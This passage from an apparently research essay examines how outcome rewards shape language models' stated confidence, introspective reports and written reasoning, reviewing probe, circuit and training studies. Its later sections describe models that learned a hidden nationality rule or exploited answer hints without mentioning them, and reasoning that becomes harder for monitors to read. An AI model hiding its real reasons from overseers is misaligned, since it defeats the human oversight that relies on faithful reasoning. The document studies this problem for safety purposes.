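Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models use their internal estimates, without asking for a report or accessing the activations. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate does on some sample questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's score. A model that can tell which questions it will get wrong should delegate those. The model has no reason to produce a confidence rating, and the game is unusual enough that phrases memorized from human writing shouldn't help much.

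Ackerman tested 17 models, the newest from August 2025, on science and trivia questions. The main problem was that a model could delegate questions just because they looked hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, length and human difficulty ratings, and, for some models, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. With these controls, the correlation between delegating a question and having earlier answered it wrong never exceeded about 0.3. Models tended to delegate more when their probabilities had been spread over several answers, with a correlation of almost 0.5 at best.

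The models often used the wrong cues to decide which questions to delegate. Nearly 30% of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, models delegated questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too often instead of delegating. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both its own solo score and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. The newer models did better, but Ackerman's comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from those of scale and other training.

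### The gap between probes and reports

Models' stated confidence may reflect only part of their internal estimates of success. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the two in Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of them, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Linear probes had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and the token.

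The comparison favors the probes, because Cacioli fitted them to 2,000 answers labeled right or wrong, while the stated confidence was not fitted to any labels. Part of the gap could therefore reflect the model's lack of training in stating its confidence rather than a lack of access to its internal estimates. But the spread of the model's probabilities over its first answer token, which also needs no labels, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70. This means the model's ordinary output contained more information about its errors than its stated confidence did.

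The gap between internal estimates and stated confidence varies with the model and the task. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* finds that probes beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning, and by less on mathematics. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, stated confidence averaged 0.52 and the value neurons 0.67, but the two tied at 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. In some cases, stated confidence is apparently about as informative as a probe, even without training for that purpose.

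### Accuracy and stated confidence point in different directions

The gap could arise because a model's stated confidence reflects its internal estimate poorly, or because it depends mostly on something else. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They fitted one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

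In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are also almost at right angles, so the finding is that these directions are about as unrelated as chance would make them. The probes' outputs can still be related. For example, if two coordinates always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first will give the same output as a probe that reads only the second, even though their directions are orthogonal.

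Miao and Ungar compared a set of ten directions for accuracy with a set of ten for stated confidence. The two sets were nearly as far apart as random ones. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the probe for stated confidence with 96–99% of its explanatory power. The best-matched combinations of directions from the two sets still had correlations of up to 0.40, so the separation is large but not complete.

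The geometry also depends on the task. With another method of finding the directions, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model had to give only a confidence rating, and −0.63 when it had to give a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this reversal a "reasoning contamination effect". But the model had to give the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from the request and not from the steps of a solution.

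The direction for stated confidence controls the confidence the model reports. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along it raised the average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 18%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how hard to push on each question. This in effect linked stated confidence to the probe's estimate of accuracy, a link that was weak or missing in the model itself. Calibration error fell from 35 percentage points to 3 in Mistral-7B, from 15 to 4 in Llama and from 36 to 11 in Qwen.

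Miao and Ungar tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the separation they found between directions for reported confidence and accuracy may not be permanent even in those. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, directions for reported confidence align with directions for answer certainty. It compares reported confidence with the model's uncertainty among the answer options, whereas Miao and Ungar compare it with how often the model is right. Both findings could hold for the same model if its reported confidence partly follows its uncertainty among the options and that uncertainty is a poor predictor of accuracy.

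### A circuit that raises stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that produce high confidence ratings after wrong answers. They worked mainly with two models of about 3 billion parameters, which answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They measured how strongly the model favored a set of high numbers over a set of low ones in each version, then estimated how much every connection in the network contributed to the difference between the versions.

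The analysis covered cases where the model favored much higher confidence numbers for its own wrong answer than for the correct answer swapped in its place. Under 0.6% of the connections reproduced most of this effect, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. The most important components were in the middle and later layers, and most of the top ten were the same across different sets of questions.

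Because of how Zhao and colleagues chose the cases, the circuit doesn't explain all stated confidence. On other questions, the correct answer raised the model's confidence or hardly changed it. Still, the circuit shows that a model can have a specific mechanism that raises its stated confidence when its answer is wrong.

Suppressing the circuit made the numbers better calibrated across all questions, but not necessarily more informative about individual answers. On one set of trivia questions, replacing the components' outputs with a fixed average reduced Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.018, and the Brier score was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and always reported 20% confidence would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16. Adjusting the components more gently gave a slightly better Brier score, 0.146, so those reports may have carried some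 information about individual answers.

### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

If stated confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it may follow some other internal quantity. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that this quantity is the model's readiness to commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave the rating.

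Kumaran calculated how well each signal predicted the later choice and how well it predicted correctness. The gap in the table is the AUROC for the choice minus the AUROC for correctness, across four models and two sets of questions.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in ten verbal classes | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
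| Calibrated probability of the answer | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

A model's stated confidence predicts what the model will do with its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The probability a model assigns to its answer predicts both about equally well. Kumaran found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models.

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that the report follows something other than the chance of success. Take the two-state toy model again, with an honest report of 90% in the high state and 30% in the low state, and suppose the model later withdraws every answer from the low state. Its report predicts withdrawals perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for correctness is only 0.81, because some answers reported at 90% are wrong and some reported at 30% are right. Even an ideal report would therefore have a gap of +0.19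 here, about the size of the gaps Kumaran measured.

Kumaran tests for this problem by removing from stated confidence everything that the answer's probability could predict. In the toy model, nothing would remain if the answer's probability matched the model's true chance of being right. In the real models, the remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to its answer, but its relationship to correctness fell to near chance. In Gemma 4, pushing activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed the later decisions to commit. Stated confidence and the decision to commit therefore seem to share an internal source that isn't simply an accurate estimate of success.

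That source might be a disposition to commit, as Kumaran concludes, or an estimate of success that is often wrong. Suppose the model's internal estimate is the true chance of success plus an error, and both the report and the decision depend on it. Removing the part that predicts correctness would leave the error, which would predict the decision but not correctness. The measurements would therefore look the same under either interpretation.

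In both cases, stated confidence is partly coupled to a quantity that guides action, rather than to the actual chance of being right. The coupling is only partial because models also act against their stated confidence, as the Qwen2.5 models did in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. Through such a coupling, an outcome reward could change stated confidence indirectly. A reward that penalizes wrong answers might make the model more selective both about committing to an answer and about stating high confidence, while a reward without that penalty might raise stated confidence on all questions.

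None of these experiments tested this by training a model with such rewards. The closest evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, which trained Llama-3.1-8B on labels that were either "answer" or "delegate". This training also brought the model's stated confidence closer to its uncertainty about the answer. Because the labels directly taught the model when to delegate, the result doesn't show that an outcome reward would have the same effect.

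### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Most of these studies examine finished models, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributed. Xu and colleagues instead compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B directly with two versions of it trained separately with RLVR. They fitted a value probe to each model and compared the top 1% of coordinates. The base model shared about 44% of these with one trained version and 45% with the other, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Much of the value information was therefore in the same place before training with the outcome reward. The comparison doesn't show whether training made the estimate more accurate or made the model rely on it more.

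To study reports, Miao and Ungar compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. A steering vector from base Llama-3.1-8B could lower the tuned model's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%, so the mechanism that sets stated confidence had survived tuning. Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the result provides little evidence about outcome rewards in particular.

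The main positive result from training on correctness alone is hard to interpret. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the model's stated confidence became more informative on mathematics. Its internal estimate might have improved, its report might have become more closely linked to that estimate, or its errors might have become easier to spot from the finished text. Probing the same model before and after training would show whether the estimate had improved. Steering the estimate at both points would show whether the report depended on it more after training.

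## Estimates written in the reasoning before the answer

The zero-gradient proof covers only reports that can't change the score. The strongest exception to the argument is an estimate written partway through the reasoning, such as "I'm not sure, let me check." Those words can change the answer, so a reward for correct answers can train the model directly on whether to write them.

### The covariance rule

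Consider one point in the reasoning where the model might express doubt. Let W be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, let π be the probability that it does, and let u be the average reward when it does. J is the average reward over everything the model might write at that point. By the formula used earlier, the gradient on the doubt's score η is π(u − J). The covariance between W and the reward R is the average of their product, πu, minus the product of their averages, πJ. These are the same number:

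∂J/∂η = π(u − J) = Cov(W, R)

Training therefore makes the model more likely to write the doubt when doing so is associated with a higher reward, and less likely when it is associated with a lower one.

In the earlier example, the toy model either keeps its draft or starts again. Suppose it now writes "looks right" before keeping the draft and "not sure" before starting again. If it is equally likely to write either phrase at first, the gradient on "not sure" is −0.1 in the high state and +0.05 in the low state, the same as the gradient on starting again. So a reward that depends only on the answer trains the model to write "not sure" when its draft is probably wrong. If the model started again only half the time after writing "not sure", both gradients would be half as large. If what it wrote didn't affect what it did next, both would be zero.

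The relevant covariance is the one at a given point in a given text, not the one across all questions. Suppose that after some training the model writes "not sure" 90% of the time in the low state and 10% of the time in the high state. In the low state, writing "not sure" still raises the chance of success from 30% to 50%, so the reward keeps reinforcing it there. This happens even though doubt appears harmful across all questions, where the model now succeeds 50% of the time after "not sure" and 84% after "looks right".

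### Doubts that rescue an answer

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested whether written doubt changes results. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 base models, cut each attempt off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length, and let the model continue, sometimes after inserting a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which doesn't identify any error. The models recovered from about 15% of the failures with such a phrase, but from almost none without one when the cut came at 90%.

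Removing expressions of doubt had the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told not to express uncertainty. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 80% to 43% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 50% to 30% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The competition has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are noisy, but all five models got worse.

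The phrases were inserted only into attempts that had already failed. The reward for expressing doubt also depends on what happens when the model's reasoning is on course to a correct answer, where doubt can waste tokens or lead the model to abandon that answer. Timing also affects the reward. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of "wait" that come before a jump in the model's probability for its answer and uses that come after it, when the model is rechecking. If the answer is already right by then, rechecking can do little to improve it.

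Kim and colleagues also argue that an internal estimate of uncertainty is "informationally inert" until the model writes it down. This seems too strong. A model computes each new token from its activations, including those at earlier positions, so an estimate can influence what the model writes next without appearing in the text. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, changed how often a model abstained by changing only its activations. Written doubt can help, but a model doesn't always need it to act on an estimate.

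### Why a model would write the estimate down

GradientDissenter argues informally for the exception in *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*. Pretraining and fine-tuning reward a model for answering questions about itself the way the training text would, not for observing anything about itself, so they might never lead it to introspect when asked. Reinforcement learning can reward introspection that affects the output, because this is sometimes useful. For example, a model given a question that is too hard could notice that it doesn't know the answer, write this in its reasoning, and so avoid making something up.

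Whether training encourages this admission depends on the reward, as it does with abstaining. Training can encourage the admission if wrong answers lose points, but discourages it if wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0. GradientDissenter also worries that any ability trained this way might be shallow. A model could learn to recognize when it doesn't know a fact without learning to examine its internal states more generally.

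The argument also doesn't explain why the model would write an estimate first. If the model can already tell that it doesn't know, it could abstain without writing anything. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, analyze when training rewards the extra step. They consider *model-free* reinforcement learning, which learns from the rewards of sampled attempts without building a model to predict how the world will respond. RLVR is model-free.

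Their framework, the *thought MDP*, extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. In a thought MDP, the agent also has a thought state, and at each step it takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. A thought action changes only the thought state and brings no reward, but it uses up a step, and each step multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1.

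Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy never thinks. If an agent thinks for k steps and then acts, its value is γᵏ times the value of acting from the thought state it reaches, where γ is the discount factor. It could do better by taking the same action immediately.

Thinking can still emerge during training, because the agent doesn't start with the best policy. Let v(s, τ) be the expected reward from outside state s and thought state τ. Hanna and Corrado show that if an improvement step replaces an ordinary action with a thought that leads to τ′, then v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ). Their proof gives the stronger condition γ v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent must expect at least 11% more reward after the thought than before it. The agent must therefore already behave better in τ′, which it reaches by thinking.

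In their worked example, an agent on a line of ten positions has to reach a goal at the right end. Initially, it walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent has learned to switch thought states and then walk right. After four rounds, it walks right without switching when it is close to the goal, but still switches first when far away. After ten rounds, it never switches, because it has learned to walk right in both thought states.

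If the model already tends to check its work after writing "not sure", the reward can reinforce those words because they trigger the checking. Once the model checks in the same situations without the words, writing them no longer improves its chance of success. In the toy example, if the model restarts in the low state whichever phrase it writes, both phrases lead to a 50% chance of success and the gradient on each is zero.

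The thought MDP discounts future rewards, but RLVR usually doesn't, so without a length limit or penalty, nothing pushes the model to drop words that have stopped helping. The proof that the best policy never thinks also assumes that the agent can learn the right action for every situation. But a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so on a hard enough problem it may never be able to find the answer without writing out the steps.

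To illustrate the benefit of written steps, Hanna and Corrado asked models to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B got 5% right when it had to answer immediately and 96% when the prompt also contained the partial sums. Ten other models also improved. Because the researchers supplied the partial sums, the models only had to do the last addition. The result shows that models can use correct intermediate text, but it doesn't test whether they would write it.

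Their other experiment shows that a thought can be useful without describing anything. They pretrained a small network to walk to one corner of a grid after the symbol "A" and to the opposite corner after "B", then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The network learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. It learned this much faster than a copy that couldn't output the symbols, which it used as instructions to itself. "I'm not sure" could work the same way in a language model's reasoning, as a cue to check rather than a report of a probability.

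### A loan officer that never mentions the rule

If reinforcement learning tends to make a model write down whatever improves its answers, a new rule that determines the reward should show up in the reasoning. Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, tested this with reasons for a decision, not estimates of success. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented loan applications listing the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote its reasoning, then recommended approval or rejection. They trained it with GRPO, giving most of the reward for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, the rest for using the right format, and none for the content of the reasoning.

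The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, mostly in a summary of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

The covariance rule helps explain this. Ignoring nationality gets half the applications right, so reasoning openly from nationality could raise the chance of a correct recommendation by up to 0.5. But if the model writes "approve, because the applicant is Canadian" once in 10,000 attempts, the gradient on that sentence is about 0.00005, compared with 0.125 for a sentence that appears half the time. Almost no group of eight attempts at an application would contain the sentence. A chat model has probably also learned to avoid citing nationality in a loan decision, and training included a penalty for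 drifting from the starting model.

Arditi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other rules, based on attributes such as gender, age, education and net income. Before training on each rule, they measured the correlation between using the attribute as a reason and giving the right recommendation. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when this correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. This is roughly what the covariance rule predicts, although their correlation is across applicants and so also reflects differences between applications. The changes were mostly small, and measuring them relied on another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether a response used an attribute as a reason. It is hard to define what counts as using an attribute this way.

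Even when the model cited the right attribute, its account of how it used that attribute could be wrong. Under a rule that approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income, the model often discussed net income. It approved applicants with deficits, calling the deficits negligible, and rejected applicants with surpluses, calling the surpluses too small to support a loan. The judge correctly counted this as using net income, but a reader could not have worked out the rule from a single response.

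### Explicit and silent solutions

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) explains the loan results as a competition between two ways of learning the rule. The model can learn to write the rule in its reasoning and follow it, or to apply the rule silently. Both earn the same reward. Training favors explicit reasoning while it still makes correct answers more likely, but this advantage disappears once the silent solution works. Whatever the model is writing by then tends to stay, even though it no longer helps.

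The essay also claims that training reinforces reasoning that correlates with reward, whether or not it helps. This is true of single updates but not of the average update, which follows the covariance rule. A better version of the claim is that text that helped earlier in training can persist after it stops helping, because nothing removes it.

To test the idea, Arditi made the trained loan model give its recommendation immediately, with no reasoning. Its agreement with the nationality rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6%, or to 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. Guessing would score 50%, so the model could apply much of the rule without written reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* attributes the remaining loss to the unfamiliar format, but the written reasoning may also have helped the model apply the rule.

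Another test seems to support the opposite conclusion. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, even though the rule now required the reverse. The final recommendation evidently depended much more on the reasoning than on the nationality in the prompt.

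These results are compatible because removing the reasoning tests whether the model can decide without it, while fixing the reasoning tests what the model uses when the reasoning is there. The reasoning itself varied with nationality. In one matched pair of applications, it treated an income shortfall of about $1,090 as a minor concern for a Canadian and as a sign of serious risk for an American. A commenter on the study suggested that the model decides early, writes a rationalization that fits the decision, and then takes its recommendation from the rationalization, which serves as a "reliable cache". Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with something close to a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay, which leaves little to decide in the last step.

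Follow-up tests support this. When the model could add more reasoning after the fixed text, 75% of recommendations stayed the same, down from 85%. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model continue, only about 37% stayed the same. When it could write more reasoning, the model often changed its recommendation in response to the new nationality, still without citing it.

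The reward does train the reasoning. If the model dwells on a Canadian applicant's debts, it will probably recommend rejection and lose the reward. The covariance rule therefore favors reasoning that leans toward approval for Canadians and toward rejection for Americans. It doesn't favor reasoning that names nationality as the cause, because the slant alone is enough to produce the rewarded decision. The commenter who proposed the cache expected even the slant to lose its influence with longer or more varied training, as the model learned to rely on the prompt directly.

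A penalty on length would probably remove useless reasoning, much as the discount does in a thought MDP. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* agrees but advises against using such a penalty, because it would also encourage models to pack their reasoning into fewer words that people might not understand.

### Hints and larger models

Anthropic ran a related test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers put a hint about the answer in multiple-choice questions. When the models used the hint, their reasoning included it 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1.

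The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding it for the outcome. They expected that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also mention more of what influenced its answers. The rate at which it mentioned the hints at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

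*Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that such a plateau appears when the model learns to do silently what it used to do in writing. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment very well, because the reward never scored the use of a hint. The training problems were mathematics and code, and the hints were in separate test questions. The early rise looks more like a side effect of learning to reason at greater length or more openly, and the plateau may only be the point where that side effect stops growing.

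Another Anthropic experiment fits the account better. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. Copying an answer from the prompt takes no written reasoning, so there was little to gain from writing about it. Anthropic notes that its tasks may have been too easy to require reasoning, and that models might find it harder to leave out their real reasons on harder tasks. Arditi and colleagues cite work in which models that learned to cheat on complex coding tasks usually described the cheating in their reasoning.

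### How often the answer depends on the reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much models rely on their reasoning across 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. The average difference, which they call the causal importance of reasoning, is zero if the model had settled on its answer before it began to write.

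Under an outcome reward, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks for Qwen2.5-3B, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Causal importance did not reliably rise with accuracy. Because the measure averages over the whole text, it can miss the influence of a few words. If an early "I'm not sure" decided the answer and a long explanation followed, the score would still be low.

A second comparison doesn't have this problem. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On many tasks, the reasoning had scored low both for causal importance and for whether a reader could recover the answer from it. Training without reasoning worked about as well on these tasks, and was on average 5 percentage points more accurate, so the model didn't need the written text to earn the reward. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points ahead.

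Tasks with higher causal importance before training also tended to have higher causal importance afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks where causal importance had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on written solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the fine-tuning. The outcome reward was the same in both cases, but the fine-tuned model already produced useful reasoning that the reward could reinforce.

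Models can solve a growing range of problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was able to solve, without written work, problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take at most 6 minutes.

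### Useful text and accurate text

An outcome reward therefore influences a written estimate when the model gets better results by writing it than by reasoning silently. Even then, the reward favors text that improves the result, and that text may not be true.

Suppose that after writing "not sure", the toy model checks its draft instead of starting again. The check corrects a wrong draft half the time and never spoils a right one. The table shows the gradients on "not sure" from even odds, first with no penalty for checking and then with a penalty of 0.1 in reward, for example for the added length.

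| State | Success after "looks right" | Success after "not sure" | Gradient, free check | Gradient, check costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.0125 | −0.0125 |
| Low | 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.0875 | +0.0625 |

If checking carries no penalty, the model learns to write "not sure" every time, including when its draft is 90% likely to be right. Writing this helps the model, but a reader learns nothing from it. If the penalty is between 0.05 and 0.35, the model learns to write "not sure" only in the low state, so the words are informative. How much a reader can learn from a written doubt depends partly on the penalty for acting on it.

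Real models seem to express doubt more often than accuracy alone would justify. Kim and colleagues examined self-corrections in four reasoning models that began without any visible error. On average, the reasoning had actually gone wrong in only about 24% of these cases. Such doubts could still be informative if reasoning without them goes wrong less than 24% of the time, but they usually don't mean that the model is mistaken.

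The reward also doesn't depend on the exact words. If "30%" and "60%" both lead the model to check its work, the reward doesn't favor the one closer to its real chance of success. And if a model happened to check its work after writing "90%" and move on after writing "30%", an outcome reward could train it to write "90%" when its draft was weak. This is unlikely because a pretrained model already tends to check its work after words of doubt, and the reward can strengthen that habit.

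## Effects on reports through shared weights

The same network produces a model's answers and its reports. If an outcome reward improves the internal estimate that guides the answers, the reports may improve too, even if they are not rewarded directly. The zero-gradient proof does not rule this out, because it covers only the report's own tokens.

### How one update changes another output

The earlier formula for how other tokens affect a report takes a simple form when the update comes from a single answer token. If the model writes token a in context s and gets advantage A, a small step of size α changes the log-probability of a report q in another context h, such as a conversation in which a user asks how sure the model is, by

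Δ log π(q | h) ≈ α · A · ⟨∇log π(a | s), ∇log π(q | h)⟩

The inner product, in angle brackets, is positive if the weight changes that make the answer more likely also make the report more likely, and negative if they make the report less likely. The total effect of a training step is the sum of the effects from all the tokens in the batch.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses this kind of analysis to study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this influence could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training response to another. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives a version of the analysis for reinforcement learning. Tomihari argues that the approximation error is negligible at the small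 learning rates developers use.

Tomihari also splits the inner product into two parts. A language model's last layer turns a vector of features into a score for every possible next token. One part of the spillover comes from changes to this last layer, and the other from changes to the layers that compute the features. If two contexts have similar feature vectors, training on one changes the other through the first part mostly by raising the rewarded token's score, whatever the second context is about. The feature vectors of different samples tend to be similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. So spillover from rewarding a "9" in an arithmetic answer could make "9" slightly more likely in a confidence rating, regardless of how sure the model is.

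Making one output less likely can also lower the probability of outputs that the update didn't target. Suppose a model gives "90%" a probability of 0.70, "80%" 0.27 and "30%" 0.03, and a step of size 1 on the scores makes "30%" less likely. The probabilities become about 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. The probability of "80%" falls by about a quarter because most of the gain goes to the output that was already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the "squeezing effect" and use it to explain why long DPO training can make even the preferred answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that GRPO also uses negative gradients. The effect is probably milder when a model trains on its own rollouts, because it is strongest when the update pushes down an unlikely output, and the model rarely samples those.

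### One feature and two readouts

Whether spillover makes reports more accurate depends on what the answer and the report have in common. In the toy model, let x be +1 in the high state and −1 in the low state. The network computes a feature wx, where w is how sharply the feature separates the two states. It has two readouts:

- The score for answering, relative to abstaining, is wx + c, where c is a general tendency to be assertive.
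- The score for "90%", relative to "30%", is b · wx + k · c.

Here b is how much the report depends on the feature, and k is how much it depends on assertiveness. If the report depends on a direction orthogonal to the feature, b is 0.

If every choice starts at even odds, the inner product between answering in state x and reporting "90%" in state x′ is (b · x · x′ + k)/4. Suppose training rewards an answer in the high state. If b = 1 and k = 0, the report improves in both states. With a step size of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, the probability of "90%" rises from 50% to about 51% in the high state and falls to about 49% in the low state. If b and k are both 0, the report doesn't change. If b = 0 and k = 1, "90%" becomes more likely in both states.

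The table shows the effect of larger changes. The Brier score is calculated for a model that answers every question, with half of the questions in each state. Perfectly accurate reports score 0.15.

| Model | "90%" in the high state | "90%" in the low state | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak feature that the report uses (w = 0.5, b = 1) | 62% | 38% | 0.29 |
| Sharper feature that the report uses (w = 2, b = 1) | 88% | 12% | 0.19 |
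| Sharper feature that the report doesn't use (w = 2, b = 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| Weak feature and a shared push toward assertiveness (w = 0.5, b = 1, c = 2, k = 1) | 92% | 82% | 0.31 |

The reward influences which of these changes occurs. Starting from even odds, a reward of −1 for wrong answers and 0 for abstaining gives a gradient of 0.15 on the sharpness w and 0.05 on the assertiveness c. If wrong answers also earn 0, the gradients are 0.075 on w and 0.15 on c. Penalizing wrong answers therefore mainly sharpens the feature, while giving them 0, as the simplest RLVR reward does, mainly makes the model more assertive. Spillover from the sharper feature could improve the report, while spillover from the added assertiveness could make it worse.

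Even the penalized reward might not improve the report. Training can improve the choice between answering and abstaining by making it depend more strongly on the feature, without changing the feature itself. If the answer's score is a · wx, the gradient on a is proportional to w, and the gradient on w is proportional to a. So the stronger the feature already is, the more training adjusts a, which doesn't affect the report. This could easily happen in real models, since Xu and colleagues found much of the value information in the same coordinates before and after RLVR. Miao and Ungar found near-orthogonal directions for accuracy and stated confidence, which also suggests that b may be small.

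### Spillover from outcome rewards

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether reports improve without being trained directly. It studies agents that state their chance of completing a task. Before training, their stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.502. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 0.559, while rewards that also scored the stated confidence raised it to between 0.820 and 0.882. In all three test environments, the entropy of the untrained model's token probabilities predicted success more accurately than its stated confidence did. The model therefore had better information about its chances than it reported, and training on the task reward alone brought little of that information into its reports.

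Fan and colleagues' larger gain in AUROC on mathematics remains the best evidence of spillover from a correctness reward. Ma and colleagues' result is closer to the push toward assertiveness. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This was presumably stated confidence, since the probability of an entire written solution would be far lower.

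Ma and colleagues explain such results with a theorem about the inner product of two gradients, one for accuracy and one for calibration. They assume that a model's more confident responses to a question are more often correct. A gradient step that improves accuracy then also raises average confidence, in proportion to the covariance between confidence and correctness. This moves an overconfident model's confidence in the wrong direction.

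But the theorem doesn't fully explain growing overconfidence, because it holds accuracy fixed when it calculates the effect on calibration. The same step raises accuracy in proportion to the variance of correctness, which is usually much larger than the covariance between confidence and correctness that determines how fast confidence rises. If half the responses are right, the variance is 0.25. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.3 with correctness, the covariance is only 0.012, so accuracy rises about 20 times as fast as confidence and the gap between them shrinks. In this idealized setting, average confidence rises only because right answers, which already came with higher confidence, become more common, not because the model states a higher number for the same answer. The increase in overconfidence that Ma and colleagues measured must have another cause,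 and shared weights are a plausible one.

### Preference training and injected concepts

Preference training produced the most striking unplanned improvement in a model's reports about itself. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The useful measure is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, because a model that always says "yes" has a high detection rate but can't tell whether a thought was injected.

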